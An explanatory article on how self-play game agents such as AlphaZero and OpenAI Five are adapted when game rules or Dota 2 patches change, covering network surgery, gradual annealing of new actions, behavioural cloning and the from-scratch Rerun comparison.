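# Retraining self-play agents when game rules, patches or variants change

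## How a self-play agent learns one game, and what a rule change breaks

Self-play trains a game-playing program without a human teacher. The program plays against current or past copies of itself, and a learning algorithm adjusts it according to the results. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind used self-play to train AlphaZero, which beat a world-champion program at each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, trained the same way at larger scale, beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2. Each victory came in one version of one game, but games change. Video game publishers issue patches, which are updates that alter the rules, numbers, items, characters or map, and chess players try variants, such as chess without castling. A good human player can usually play a variant tolerably within minutes. Whether a trained network can do anything similar depends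 a good deal on how it learned the original game.

### The training loop

Long before self-play, game programs had two parts, which Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as a search function and an evaluation function. The search function looks ahead through possible continuations, much as a human player does, and the evaluation function scores how good each position is. In older chess programs, people largely wrote the evaluation function themselves, assigning points for features such as a bishop or a well-sheltered king, whereas AlphaZero learns its evaluation function.

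The agent's neural network takes in a position *s* and produces two outputs, (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*). The first is the policy, a probability for every possible move. The second is the value estimate, a number between −1 and 1 that predicts how the game will end, where +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. Both depend on the network's weights, millions of adjustable numbers that start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

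Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the loop that improves them. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in training means 800 simulated continuations from the present position. A simulation favours moves that the policy rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that the search has not yet tried often. When it arrives at a new position it takes the network's value estimate there and passes that number back along the line of moves that led to it. After 800 simulations the program counts how often the search went down each move. Those counts give a second set of probabilities, **π**, which is generally better than **p** because it rests on looking ahead. The program picks its move from **π** and plays on to the end of the game, where the rules supply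 the result, *z*. Training then nudges the weights (written θ) so as to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the value estimate gets closer to the actual result, and the second shrinks as the policy gets closer to the search's output. The third only keeps the weights from growing large. The updated network then plays the next games, where its search starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats. In chess, training took 44 million games, played in nine hours on DeepMind's hardware.

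OpenAI Five learns by a related loop without tree search. It plays Dota 2, a game made by Valve. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and gathers gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team can see only the ground near its own units and buildings. A match lasts about 45 minutes.

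*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agent chooses each of its roughly 20,000 actions in a match. A network of about 159 million weights turns the history of observations into probabilities over actions, and the agent draws one. The network also predicts future reward, and this prediction is called the value estimate. Training makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than predicted, and less probable if it led to less. OpenAI's engineers set the reward at 5 points for a win, −1 for the death of one's own hero and 0.006 for each unit of gold, among other rewards and penalties, so the value estimate predicts points and only indirectly the result of the match. The agent plays 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, because an agent that only has to beat its latest version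 can forget how to handle other styles of play. When OpenAI (2018) first announced the system, it was playing 180 years' worth of games a day.

### Where the rules sit

The rules of a game enter such an agent at four points, and people write three of them by hand.

AlphaZero encodes each chess observation as a stack of 119 grids, each the size of the board. Separate grids mark each player's pieces by type, such as the player's own knights or the opponent's rooks, for each of the last eight positions. Four grids record only who may still castle and on which side, so the castling rule has its own inputs. OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 numbers at each step, including health, positions, the time until a spell is ready again, and labels for the items each hero carries.

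The agent also has a list of possible actions. AlphaZero's chess policy has 4,672 outputs, 73 for each of the 64 squares. Of the 73, 56 are for moving the piece on that square one to seven squares in one of eight directions, eight are for knight moves, and nine are for promoting a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook. Most of the 4,672 moves are illegal in any given position, so the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

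Both agents need a simulator, the program that carries out moves and determines the result, to play their training games. AlphaZero also runs the simulator at every simulated move of its tree search, in both training and tournament games. OpenAI Five does not run a copy of Dota 2 ahead of the real match to see what an action would lead to.

An engineer can open any of these and change a line, but the weights contain no line that states how a bishop moves or what a spell does. They encode only judgements that worked over millions of games under the old rules, and nobody knows how to directly correct the judgements that a new rule has made false. OpenAI Five has some other hand-written parts, such as scripts that decide the order in which heroes buy items. A patch can make those outdated too, but people can at least read them.

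### What different changes break

The mildest kind of rule change alters a number. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) examines nine small changes to the rules of chess. One of them makes stalemate, where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, a win for the side that forces it instead of a draw. The software then scores stalemate as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser instead of 0. The board, pieces and moves stay the same, so a network trained on ordinary chess would still run on the variant.

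Its evaluations would be out of date, though. Many endings in which one side is a pawn ahead are draws only because the best that side can do is stalemate the enemy king. The old value estimate would put these near 0, although they are now wins. It would also misjudge earlier positions, since an exchange of pieces that leads to such an ending should now be valued much more highly. AlphaZero's search should reduce these errors somewhat because its simulator applies the new scoring, so the program would find a forced stalemate a few moves deep even with its old weights. It would still rely on the old estimates for anything beyond the reach of the search.

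OpenAI Five does not use search, but some of the numbers a patch can change are among its inputs. These include attack damage, movement speed and the waiting time on each ability, so it receives the new values with its next observation. The engineers also varied heroes' starting armour and speed at random during training, so a patch that changes one of these within that range may do little harm. The agent can sometimes adapt even when an input is missing. An early version had no input for certain zones of falling projectiles. OpenAI's engineers saw it learn to walk out of them because it could observe its own health dropping, but it did not learn to avoid walking in.

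A new item or move can stop the old network from running at all. OpenAI Five moved to Dota 2 version 7.20 in December 2018. That version added new items, an extra slot for carrying them and a changed map. The old network had no inputs for the extra slot and no way to choose the new items. A network layer multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights, and the two have to match in size. If the list gets longer and the table doesn't change, the multiplication is undefined and the program stops with an error. Even a small mismatch causes this. According to the log that Berner and colleagues kept, adapting to 7.20 and adding one other observation at the same time took the network from 157,650,795 weights to 157,679,655, an increase of less than 0.02%.

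A worse problem occurs when a patch changes what the network's inputs mean but not their size. If a patch renumbers the items, the network will still run without an error, even though an old label now stands for a different object.

Whether a new move changes the shape of the network depends on whether the encoding already includes an output for it. Another of the nine chess variants lets a pawn advance two squares from its third rank as well as its second. AlphaZero's action list already contains "two squares forward" for every square, because a rook or queen may need it, so the new pawn move would require no new output. The program would only have to stop blocking it. But the old network would have no training in when a pawn should make the move, because it was always illegal in ordinary chess. A rule change that looks large to a player can therefore require only a small change to the software,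 and vice versa.

Moving to a different game may change the board, the rules, and the network's inputs and outputs all at once. Shogi is played on a nine-by-nine board, and players may return captured pieces to the board as their own. AlphaZero's encoding of shogi uses 362 input grids and 11,259 possible moves, compared with 119 and 4,672 for chess, and 17 and 362 for Go. A trained chess network therefore cannot accept a shogi position as input. Silver and colleagues kept the algorithm and nearly all its settings the same across the three games but trained a separate network for each.

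### What can be done, and how to tell whether it worked

The study of transfer in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward, of which self-play is one form) is older than either system. Its core idea, as Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, put it, is that experience with one task can help an agent learn a related one. The possible responses to a rule change differ mainly in how much of the old experience they keep, and when someone has to do the work:

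- Zero-shot transfer means running the old network on the changed game with no further training. It is free, and possible only if the inputs and outputs still fit.
- Fine-tuning means training the old network further, on the changed game, from the weights it already has.
- Surgery is OpenAI's name for editing a trained network offline so that it fits a changed game or architecture and keeps its skill. Training then resumes.
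- Training from scratch throws the old weights away and starts from random ones. Berner and colleagues call this the safe and common response, and it works for any change at all, if one can pay for it.
- Training across many rule sets means varying the rules during the original training, in the hope that a later change falls within what the network has practised. Someone has to think of it beforehand.
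- In-context adaptation leaves the weights alone. The agent improves from what it observes during the task itself, rather as a person does over the first few rounds of an unfamiliar card game.

To compare these, one needs to know how well the agent plays just after the change, how much training it needs to recover, and what level it finally reaches. Research on transfer uses similar measures. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) defines the jumpstart as the gain in initial performance from transfer, the time to threshold as the learning needed to reach a chosen level, and asymptotic performance as the level at which learning settles. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a ratio, the final performance with transfer divided by the final performance without it. A ratio below one means that transfer did lasting harm. This harm is easy to overlook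 if one measures only the jumpstart and time to threshold, because an agent may start well ahead, recover quickly and still end up worse than one trained from scratch.

All three are harder to measure than they sound. Skill ratings are relative to opponents, and a rule change distorts the comparison. Berner and colleagues point out that two agents trained on different versions of Dota 2 have to play each other on one version, which gives an advantage to the agent trained on it. A new chess variant may have no established opponents, and Tomašev and colleagues relied partly on a former world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, to assess their networks.

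One can measure the work of retraining an agent after a rule change in games, training steps, hours or computation. For the largest systems the usual unit is the PFlops/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Whether the original training counts depends on why it was done. If the old network exists anyway, only the extra training counts. If somebody trained on the first game purely to prepare for the second, both stages count, and the total may exceed what training directly on the second game would have taken. For a patch, counting only the extra training seems right, since nobody trains on an old version of Dota 2 to get better at the next one.

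When it announced OpenAI Five, OpenAI hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". AlphaZero shows that a learning method can be general in that sense while each network it produces plays only one game. If an agent needs a lot of retraining after a small patch, its network might have learned little beyond the habits of a single version, or most of what it learned might still be sound and the training method slow to correct the rest. Experiments by Berner and colleagues give some support to the second explanation, because early in training, using each piece of game data even two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning.

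## OpenAI Five: carrying a trained network through Dota 2 patches

OpenAI's engineers trained OpenAI Five from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During that time, they moved one network through three new versions of Dota 2, more than tripled its size, and repeatedly added new observations and actions. After each change, they used "surgery" to adapt the network, then resumed training from where it had stopped.

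Three days before the run began, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2018) wrote about OpenAI's upcoming match that August at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. The agent did not yet play with wards (items that reveal part of the map) or Roshan (a powerful neutral monster), and he assumed that it would have to train from scratch to learn them. He added that he would be wrong if OpenAI could fine-tune its bots. OpenAI was able to do this, which was faster than retraining from scratch.

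Berner and colleagues give three reasons why OpenAI Five's game or training setup changed about every two weeks. The engineers revised the training process and the network as they learned what worked. They had also started with a simplified game and gradually added the missing parts. Finally, Valve kept releasing new versions of Dota 2, which the agent had to play in order to face human opponents. Most of what the old network had learned probably still applied after each change, but it was hard to identify which weights held the part that did not. Training from scratch would have avoided that problem but taken months each time. The team adopted version 7.21d eight days before the match against the world champions, OG, which was too little time to train a new network.

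### Enlarging the network without changing its play

In the simplest case the game, the observations and the actions all stay the same, and the engineers only want a bigger network. The new policy π̂ then has to match the old policy π exactly:

π̂(*o*) = π(*o*) for every observation *o*

The new network must give each action the same probability as the old one did, whatever the agent observes. The idea comes from Net2Net, an earlier method for enlarging a network without changing the function it computes.

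A single unit is enough to show how this works. Suppose it receives the inputs *x* = (1, 2) through weights of 0.5 and −1, and adds a bias (a constant) of 0.5. Leaving out the nonlinear step that usually follows, its output is

0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 2 + 0.5 = −1

An outgoing weight of 2 turns this into −2, which goes on to the next layer. Now an engineer adds a second unit beside it, with random incoming weights of, say, 0.3 and 0.7 and a random bias of −0.2. For the same inputs this unit produces 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.5. The engineer sets its outgoing weight to 0, so the next layer receives

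2 × (−1) + 0 × 1.5 = −2

just as before. The new unit adds nothing whatever the inputs are, so the wider network plays exactly like the old one. For a whole layer with incoming weights *W*₁, biases *B*₁ and outgoing weights *W*₂, the engineers add rows of random numbers to *W*₁ and *B*₁ and columns of zeros to *W*₂.

The new unit can still learn. Training adjusts an outgoing weight in proportion to the output of the unit behind it, here 1.5, so the weight moves away from zero as soon as a different result would have been better. If it reaches 0.1, the next layer receives −1.85. The incoming weights have to be random because new units with identical weights would get identical corrections and remain copies of each other. Setting all of the new unit's weights to zero would be worse still, because its output would be 0 and its outgoing weight would never get a correction. Its incoming weights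 would get none either, since nothing downstream would depend on them.

For a new observation, the zero goes on the incoming side. If the original unit gets a third input with the value 7 and a weight of 0, it still produces −1. No random numbers are needed, because the new input differs from the existing ones and training can already tell them apart. The condition above does need rewording, since the old and new networks no longer take the same list of numbers. Berner and colleagues therefore go back one step, to the state *s* of the game. If an encoder *E* turned that state into the old observations, and *Ê* turns it into the longer list, the requirement is

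π̂(*Ê*(*s*)) = π(*E*(*s*)) for every state *s*

Most surgeries changed the observations. In October 2018, for example, the engineers added three numbers that count down to the next appearance of neutral monsters, bounties and runes.

The exact method failed on the LSTM, the network's memory layer. At each step an LSTM receives its own previous output along with the new observations, so every unit feeds back into the others. When the engineers doubled it from 2,048 to 4,096 units, they found no way to give the new units random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. New weights of ordinary size would have disturbed the existing memory, and zeros would have left the new units permanently identical. The engineers instead used small random weights, choosing by experiment the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill. TrueSkill is a rating based on match results, in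 which a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger agent wins 80% of the time. The biggest enlargement of the run therefore did not preserve the policy exactly, but only kept the agent from getting noticeably worse at winning.

The training algorithm, Adam, uses running averages of each weight's past gradients to size the next update. After surgery these averages no longer suit the network, so the engineers set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours. The agent played games during this time, which rebuilt the averages without changing the weights. This also gave the mix of training games time to return to normal.

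The engineers also had to convert the stored older versions of the agent, which it still played against, to the new format. Precision matters more for these versions because they no longer train. If surgery makes the current agent slightly worse, training can repair the damage, but the older versions would stay weaker for the rest of the run, and the agent would practise against poorer opponents.

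All this took a good deal of work by hand. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated some of it in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*. Their program keeps a named list of the inputs to the old and new networks and works out which weights each input affects. It can do this by setting every input but one to zero and checking which weights training would then adjust. In the example above, training on the inputs (0, 1) would adjust the incoming weight of −1 but not the 0.5. The program then compares the two networks, copies the weights that still serve the same inputs, even if those inputs have moved within the list, and marks the rest for new values.

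Raiman and colleagues tried this on the network that had played OG, adding 12 new inputs for each hero, and the program carried over 98.68% of the weights. A variant that traces inputs with true-or-false flags got the same result in 38 seconds instead of 15 minutes. The percentage does not measure how well the agent played afterwards. Tracing also becomes imprecise after one fully connected layer, because the inputs have mixed, and the program can then follow only groups of inputs that the network has processed separately. Raiman and colleagues left open how to continue training without scrambling the carried-over weights.

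### When the game itself changes

If the rules change, keeping the policy identical is no longer the right goal, because a good move may have become a bad one. The engineers could then only make the new network fit and let it learn. This was easy for some changes, such as new versions of Dota 2. Berner and colleagues found that simply installing a new version on the machines that ran the training games was "relatively stable", because the old policy played well enough on it to adapt smoothly.

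The engineers still introduced changes gradually whenever possible, a process they called annealing. At first, no training games included the new rule or action. The engineers then slowly raised the share of games with the change to 100%. If the agent's rating dropped, they went back and tried again more slowly.

The engineers had previously made one such change without annealing. It involved buyback, which lets a Dota 2 player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once instead of waiting. A hand-written script had made this decision for OpenAI Five. When the engineers handed it to the network all at once, the network at first used buyback less well than the script had. Since the agent was playing copies of itself, its teammates and opponents all misused buyback too, and it began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone did so. Its overall skill fell significantly. Berner and colleagues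 think it would probably have recovered, but perhaps only by using a large amount of computation to relearn things it had already learned. With annealing, the script still handles buyback in most games at first, so the rest of the strategy stays in place while the network learns to use buyback. The log of the run lists buyback among the successful changes of 14 December 2018.

The agent sometimes did the opposite and learned very quickly never to use a new action, probably because its first clumsy attempts went badly. It then never encountered the few situations where the action helps, and it could even lose other skills that depended on the action. OpenAI Five's only training data came from its own play, so one bad habit changed nearly all of the data and could make the agent forget the rest of the game. This does not usually happen to a human player who misuses a new option.

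### How much of this was about patches

The log that Berner and colleagues published lists 15 dated changes after the start of the run, only three of which are new versions of Dota 2. In nearly all the others, OpenAI gave the agent more to observe or do in an unchanged game. OpenAI added more heroes in September 2018, an item called the Bottle in October and another called Divine Rapier in November, and made many small improvements to the observations.

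Counts of the surgeries differ. The main text of the paper gives "over twenty", while Raiman and colleagues give 20 in their abstract and 18 in a chart caption. The log has 15 rows, but several combine multiple changes, for a total of 25 separate entries. These differences matter little as long as readers don't take "twenty surgeries" to mean twenty patches.

Little of the network was new after each version upgrade, as its sizes before and after show. The doubling of the LSTM is included for comparison.

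| Date | Change | Weights before | Weights after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2018 | Dota 2 version 7.19 | 43,436,520 | 43,559,322 | 122,802 |
| 26 August 2018 | LSTM doubled | 43,805,274 | 156,737,674 | 112,932,400 |
| 20 December 2018 | Version 7.20 and one new observation | 157,650,795 | 157,679,655 | 28,860 |
| 5 April 2019 | Version 7.21 | 158,495,991 | 158,502,815 | 6,824 |

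The network grew by about 115 million weights from start to finish. The LSTM accounts for 98% of this growth, and the three version upgrades together account for about 0.14%. Editing the network for a patch was therefore a small job, and any difficulty lay in the training that followed. These figures don't measure how many of the old weights had to change their values after a patch, which could have been most of them.

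It is hard to tell how much skill the agent lost at each upgrade. The published rating curve is little help because Berner and colleagues rated every stage of the agent on the final version of the game, which puts the earlier stages at a disadvantage. The curve bends at about the point where the team moved to version 7.20 and gave the agent control of buyback, and they attribute the bend partly to their rating method.

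The match against OG is better evidence of how quickly the agent adapted, at least to the last upgrade. Eight days after the switch to version 7.21, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 on that version. Training had used about 770 PFlops/s-days by the day of the match and 820 when the run ended nine days later. If it ran at the same pace before the match, those eight days took about 45 PFlops/s-days, or 6% of all the compute used up to then, and the agent may well have recovered sooner. That is little retraining for a system that needed ten months to get that good, and it suggests that most of what the network had learned still applied in the new version.

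The engineers did make things easier for the agent. OpenAI wrote in its April 2019 post on the match that it had removed the hero Lich from the agent's pool because version 7.20 had changed his abilities significantly, so the test no longer included the hero the patch affected most. People also made small adjustments to the rewards when the game changed versions. Scripts that people could rewrite still decided which items to buy, and the log leaves out improvements to scripts. The network got through three patches with the engineers' help, playing with 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

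### Adding heroes

Adding a hero resembles a small patch, because its new abilities interact with those of every other hero. Berner and colleagues tested how much a larger pool slows learning by training several agents from scratch with different numbers of heroes. Early training was about 0.8 times as fast with 80 heroes as with 17. They conclude that an agent could reach the same high level with 80 heroes in roughly 20% more training time (strictly, a speed of 0.8 means 25% more), but warn that the gap could widen later in training.

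Adding heroes to the existing agent went less well. Training had slowed very little when OpenAI went from 5 heroes to 18, and it expected the same with a larger pool. After The International in August 2018, it spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25 heroes. The agent's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI did not have time to find out why. It suggested that the network might be too small, that the new heroes might need better-matched opponents, or that they might need more time to catch up with the old ones.

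The two results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The test games in the 80-hero experiment used only the smallest pool, which had five heroes, so they show how much the extra heroes hold back an agent's play with those five, not how well it plays all 80. The agent in that experiment also started learning all its heroes at the same time. An agent that gets a new hero after training has to learn it against opponents who have had months of practice with theirs, and it loses most of the time at first. OpenAI compared this to a person learning a new hero when everyone else has already mastered one.

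This result is less encouraging for handling patches than the version upgrades were. OpenAI Five adapted quickly when most of the game stayed familiar, but when it had to learn something substantial and new, several weeks were not enough to reach the level it had elsewhere, even with its existing skill.

### What surgery could not do

Surgery could add parts to a network but seldom remove them. In the worked example, deleting the second input would change the unit's output from −1 to 1, which would change the policy. OpenAI Five therefore kept receiving some observations that no longer meant anything, which the engineers set to constant values. It also received one item of information twice, because the engineers had first entered it as an ordinary number to save work and had to keep that version when they later encoded it properly.

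An engineer can remove an input that never varies. If the second input in the example is always 2, it always contributes −2, so deleting it and lowering the bias from 0.5 to −1.5 leaves the result unchanged. The team may have used this method for the removals of obsolete observations recorded in two log entries, from October and November 2018.

A leftover from an abandoned experiment slightly weakened the agent. The engineers had briefly varied a setting called team spirit, which controls how far the five heroes share their rewards, and had given the agent a code of 128 learned numbers for the current setting. They dropped the idea but left one fixed code in place, reasoning that it would now act only as a bias. Later, while debugging a failed surgery, a team member replaced the 128 numbers with zeros, and the edited agent won about 55% of its games against the unedited one. Changing the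 numbers in random directions made the agent worse. Berner and colleagues do not know why zero is special. They suspect that training had missed the improvement because the agent's total reward, which also counts things like gold, stayed about the same even though it won more often.

Many surgeries failed outright, and the log omits those that the team reverted. The run lasted ten months but included only 180 days of training. Restarts and reversals took up the rest, though surgery did not cause all of them. Keeping the old network may also have limited the agent's final skill, since an agent that OpenAI later trained from scratch on the final version became stronger than the one it had carried through every change.

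Surgery did, however, give the engineers a strong agent to experiment on at all times. Some additions, such as Divine Rapier, matter only in skilled play. To test one of these on a fresh network, the engineers would first have had to train the network to that level.

### Other ways to keep what an agent has learned

OpenAI's robotics team had a similar problem and solved part of it differently. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network in simulation for several months while they changed the simulator, the settings and the network itself. Their design turned each type of observation into a list of 512 numbers and summed the lists, so they could easily add a new type as one more list in the sum. This design did not help when they wanted to add a layer or change the number of units.

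Akkaya and colleagues used behavioural cloning, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one. They loaded both into memory, with the old network as teacher and the new one as student. At every step, training reduced the difference between the two networks' action probabilities and between their value estimates. The student chose the actions, so it trained on the teacher's outputs in situations that its own mistakes had led to, which the teacher alone might never have reached. They found that this worked "surprisingly well" and that students started out very close to the teacher's level.

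Cloning removes the main restriction of surgery, because the student can have any architecture, including a smaller one, and carries no leftover parts. But cloning requires extra training, whereas surgery only edits a file, and cloning works only if the list of possible actions stays the same. A patch that adds an item adds an action that the teacher was never trained to use. For Dota 2, cloning could have removed leftover parts from the network between patches, but surgery or something like it would still have been necessary when a patch arrived.

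Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making this kind of reuse standard, so that researchers would rarely train an agent from scratch. They called OpenAI's surgery an ad hoc solution because it can convert a network only to certain larger architectures. They wanted to transfer skill between agents that learn in different ways. OpenAI Five has a policy, but some other agents estimate how much reward each action will bring and take the action with the highest estimate, and those estimates can't be copied from a policy because it doesn't contain them.

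Their method, QDagger, trains the student first on stored data from the teacher and then on the student's own games. In both phases it minimises the sum

(error in the student's reward estimates) + λ × (disagreement with the teacher's choices)

The weight λ shrinks to zero during training so that the student can overtake an imperfect teacher. Agarwal and colleagues tested QDagger on ten Atari games. The teacher had trained for 400 million frames, while the student trained for 10 million and had the teacher's help for only the first 6 million. QDagger was the only method they tried that surpassed the teacher within those 10 million frames. A student that learned from scratch reached about 39% of the teacher's score. On a simulated running task, the student with a teacher was ahead at first, but the student without one caught up and they finished level.

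These experiments change the agent but not the Atari games, so they are only indirect evidence about patches. The closest they come to a new environment is a task in steering high-altitude balloons, where the teacher had first trained on a different simulator that covered a wider region. Some students matched or beat the teacher, but further training made the teacher better than any of them, so it seems best to keep the old network where it still fits. A student's gains also depend on its teacher, even among teachers with similar scores. This makes results harder to reproduce, because anyone starting from scratch would have to recreate the teacher first.

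More recent work addresses parts of the problem. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the reuse of old policies as a common approach but rates most such methods as hard to scale. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a new module to the network for each task and lets it draw on the earlier ones. When five earlier policies held nothing useful for a sixth task, based on the game Space Invaders, the new module soon overrode them and did as well as an agent trained from scratch. Surgery has no comparable safeguard against old behavior that no longer helps. *LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) combines stored policies to meet a new goal without further play. In simple grid worlds this sometimes beat training from scratch, but it did worse when success depended on long chains of steps, as it does in Dota 2.

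The recent work closest to the OpenAI Five run is probably *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), which trains an agent for another game between two teams of five heroes. The agent practises in a learned imitation of the game, and training continues without interruption when an improved imitation replaces the old one. To keep a bad imitation from ruining the agent, the training penalises the agent for moving too far from an anchor, the version of it that has done best in the real game so far. A new version becomes the anchor only after 300 real games on each side of the map. The anchor guards against the kind of collapse that buyback caused, but the rules of the real game and the shape of the network stay fixed throughout.

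Patches still cause problems for trained agents. Balatro is a single-player card game built around poker hands, and patches have changed its scoring and the rarity of some of its cards. *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro* (2026) describes "version drift", in which an agent trained on a simulator of an outdated version learns strategies that fail on the current one. The solution in that case was to write a new simulator.

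Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, replace the trained network with a program written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex, running on the model GPT-6 Astra, reads the source code of a game or control task and writes a program that plays it. They report that these programs match or beat conventionally trained agents after far less practice, on benchmarks that include small StarCraft battles and simple grid worlds. Such a program has no weights to carry over. If a rule changed, the coding agent could read the new source code and revise the lines that depended on that rule, whereas nobody could correct OpenAI Five this directly. It is unclear whether the approach would work for Dota 2, whose rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

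## Rerun: training OpenAI Five again from scratch

OpenAI ended OpenAI Five's training in April 2019. By then its engineers had settled the code, the network design and the game rules, among other things they had been changing for ten months. They used these final versions to train a second agent, Rerun, from random weights. They wanted to measure how much time surgery had saved, and to check that the final code could produce an agent as good as OpenAI Five without repeating those changes during training.

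Berner and colleagues report that Rerun, the agent retrained from scratch, won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which corresponds to a gap of about 20 points on the TrueSkill scale. Rerun used 150 ± 5 PFlops/s-days of computation, compared with the 770 ± 50 that OpenAI Five had used by the day it beat OG. Rerun was still improving when the engineers stopped training it.

The paper gives two end dates for Rerun's training. The main text gives the dates as 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is less than four weeks, but also describes the run as two months long. An appendix gives the end date as 12 July, 55 days after the start. The July date is almost certainly right, because the run's schedule includes a change of settings on day 42.

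### How much time surgery saved

Berner and colleagues estimate that the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10 if they had spent two months training a new agent after each of their about twenty major surgeries. They call this comparison naive, and add that they would probably have made fewer changes if each had required retraining.

A team that had to spend two months retraining after each change would surely have saved up the small additions, which were most of the changes, and made them together. It would also have had little reason to train every intermediate agent to world-champion level. But Rerun took two months with settings that the engineers had spent ten months finding, so the early restarts would have been slower.

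Only the three new versions of Dota 2 forced OpenAI to make changes. An initial run and three restarts, each needing as much compute and time as Rerun, would have used 4 × 150 = 600 PFlops/s-days and taken eight months. OpenAI Five used 770 PFlops/s-days, so taken at face value, this estimate means that surgery saved no computation. Berner and colleagues do not make this comparison.

Training at Rerun's rate was not possible in 2018, because nobody yet had the necessary code and settings. The restarts would also have come at bad times. Version 7.19 was released in the same month as The International, and version 7.21 eight days before the match against OG. Rerun had a TrueSkill of 210 on day 13 and 258 on day 42, a gap so large that the day 13 agent would almost never beat the later one. An agent with only eight days of training would have been far too weak to beat OG.

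More machines would not have solved this, because fitting 55 days of training into eight would take a speedup of about seven. In small experiments on early training, using eight times as much data for each update made learning only about 2.5 times as fast, although Berner and colleagues suspect that the gain is larger later on. A restart looks practical only for the upgrade to version 7.20, which came in December, more than three months before the next version. Surgery mainly allowed OpenAI to have a strong agent ready on dates that other people had set.

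### What the compute figures leave out

To estimate the computation, Berner and colleagues split each run into segments and, for each one, multiplied the number of weight updates by the number of GPUs and by the operations each GPU performed per update. They counted only the GPUs that adjusted the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the spending. Another 30% went on GPUs that chose the agents' moves in training games, 30% on the CPUs that ran Dota 2, and 10% on everything else. The ratio between the two agents' estimates is still a useful comparison if OpenAI divided its spending in about the same way both times, but the figure of 150 PFlops/s-days leaves out most of the resources needed to train an agent like Rerun.

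The figures also depend on which training is counted. By convention, researchers report only the final training run and leave out failed attempts and preliminary studies. OpenAI Five's total includes its first five months of training because the engineers used surgery instead of throwing the network away and starting again. Berner and colleagues therefore advise taking that figure "with a large grain of salt". Rerun's figure, by contrast, leaves out the earlier run, from which the engineers learned how to train it. Counting both runs gives about 970 PFlops/s-days for Rerun, the stronger agent.

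For a patch, it is more useful to compare adapting the old network with training a new one. OpenAI Five used roughly 45 PFlops/s-days on version 7.21 before the match, which was a small part of its own total but 30% of what Rerun used. Adapting still took much less compute than starting again, though the saving was smaller than the size of the original run suggests.

### Why the older network was weaker

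Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five "ultimately plateaued at a weaker skill level" than a fresh network could reach, and they leave the cause to future work. The two runs differed in many ways besides the network's age and the repeated rule changes, so the comparison can't show that either caused the plateau.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of Dota 2 in training | 4 | 1 |
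| Rounds of training (32 weight updates each) | over 220,000 | about 56,000 |
| Units in the memory layer | 2,048, later 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate (size of each weight adjustment) | moved between 0.00005 and 0.000001 | lowered from 0.00005 to 0.000005 |
| Average uses of each piece of game data | 0.8 to 2.7 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| How far ahead the agent counts rewards | 60 to 840 seconds | 180 to 360 seconds |

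Some of these differences probably hurt OpenAI Five. The engineers lacked the resources to test settings in separate runs, so they tried them on the agent itself and reversed the ones that failed. In the last days before The International, they repeatedly changed the learning rate, hoping for a sudden improvement. They later concluded that people under time pressure are bad at choosing such numbers. At times the agent also trained on the same data more than twice on average. In tests on new networks, this much reuse slowed learning badly. Rerun followed a simple schedule in which only four settings changed.

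An agent can stop improving because of its training settings alone. Agarwal and colleagues took an Atari agent that had nearly stopped improving after 200 million frames, lowered its learning rate and trained it for one million more frames. Its score rose by 50%. No such experiment exists for OpenAI Five. Not every difference between OpenAI Five and Rerun favoured Rerun, either. For example, OpenAI Five had a longer time horizon, and lengthening the horizon made a trained agent stronger in a separate test.

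OpenAI compared the two agents on version 7.21, which OpenAI Five trained on only for its last 17 days. At the pace of its last nine days, OpenAI Five used about 95 PFlops/s-days on that version, while Rerun used all of its 150 there. OpenAI Five therefore had less practice on version 7.21 despite having more than five times as much total training, though much of its earlier experience carried over.

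The faults that surgery left in the network seem too small to explain much of the gap of about 20 TrueSkill points between OpenAI Five and Rerun. The engineers measured the effect of only one, the leftover code for team spirit, which lowered the agent's rating by a little over one point.

A long training history can also help. When the engineers trained Rerun with every item available from the start, rewards and TrueSkill fell as the agents began to use Divine Rapier. This item greatly strengthens a hero, but it falls to the ground when the hero dies, and either team can pick it up. With the item banned, TrueSkill kept rising.

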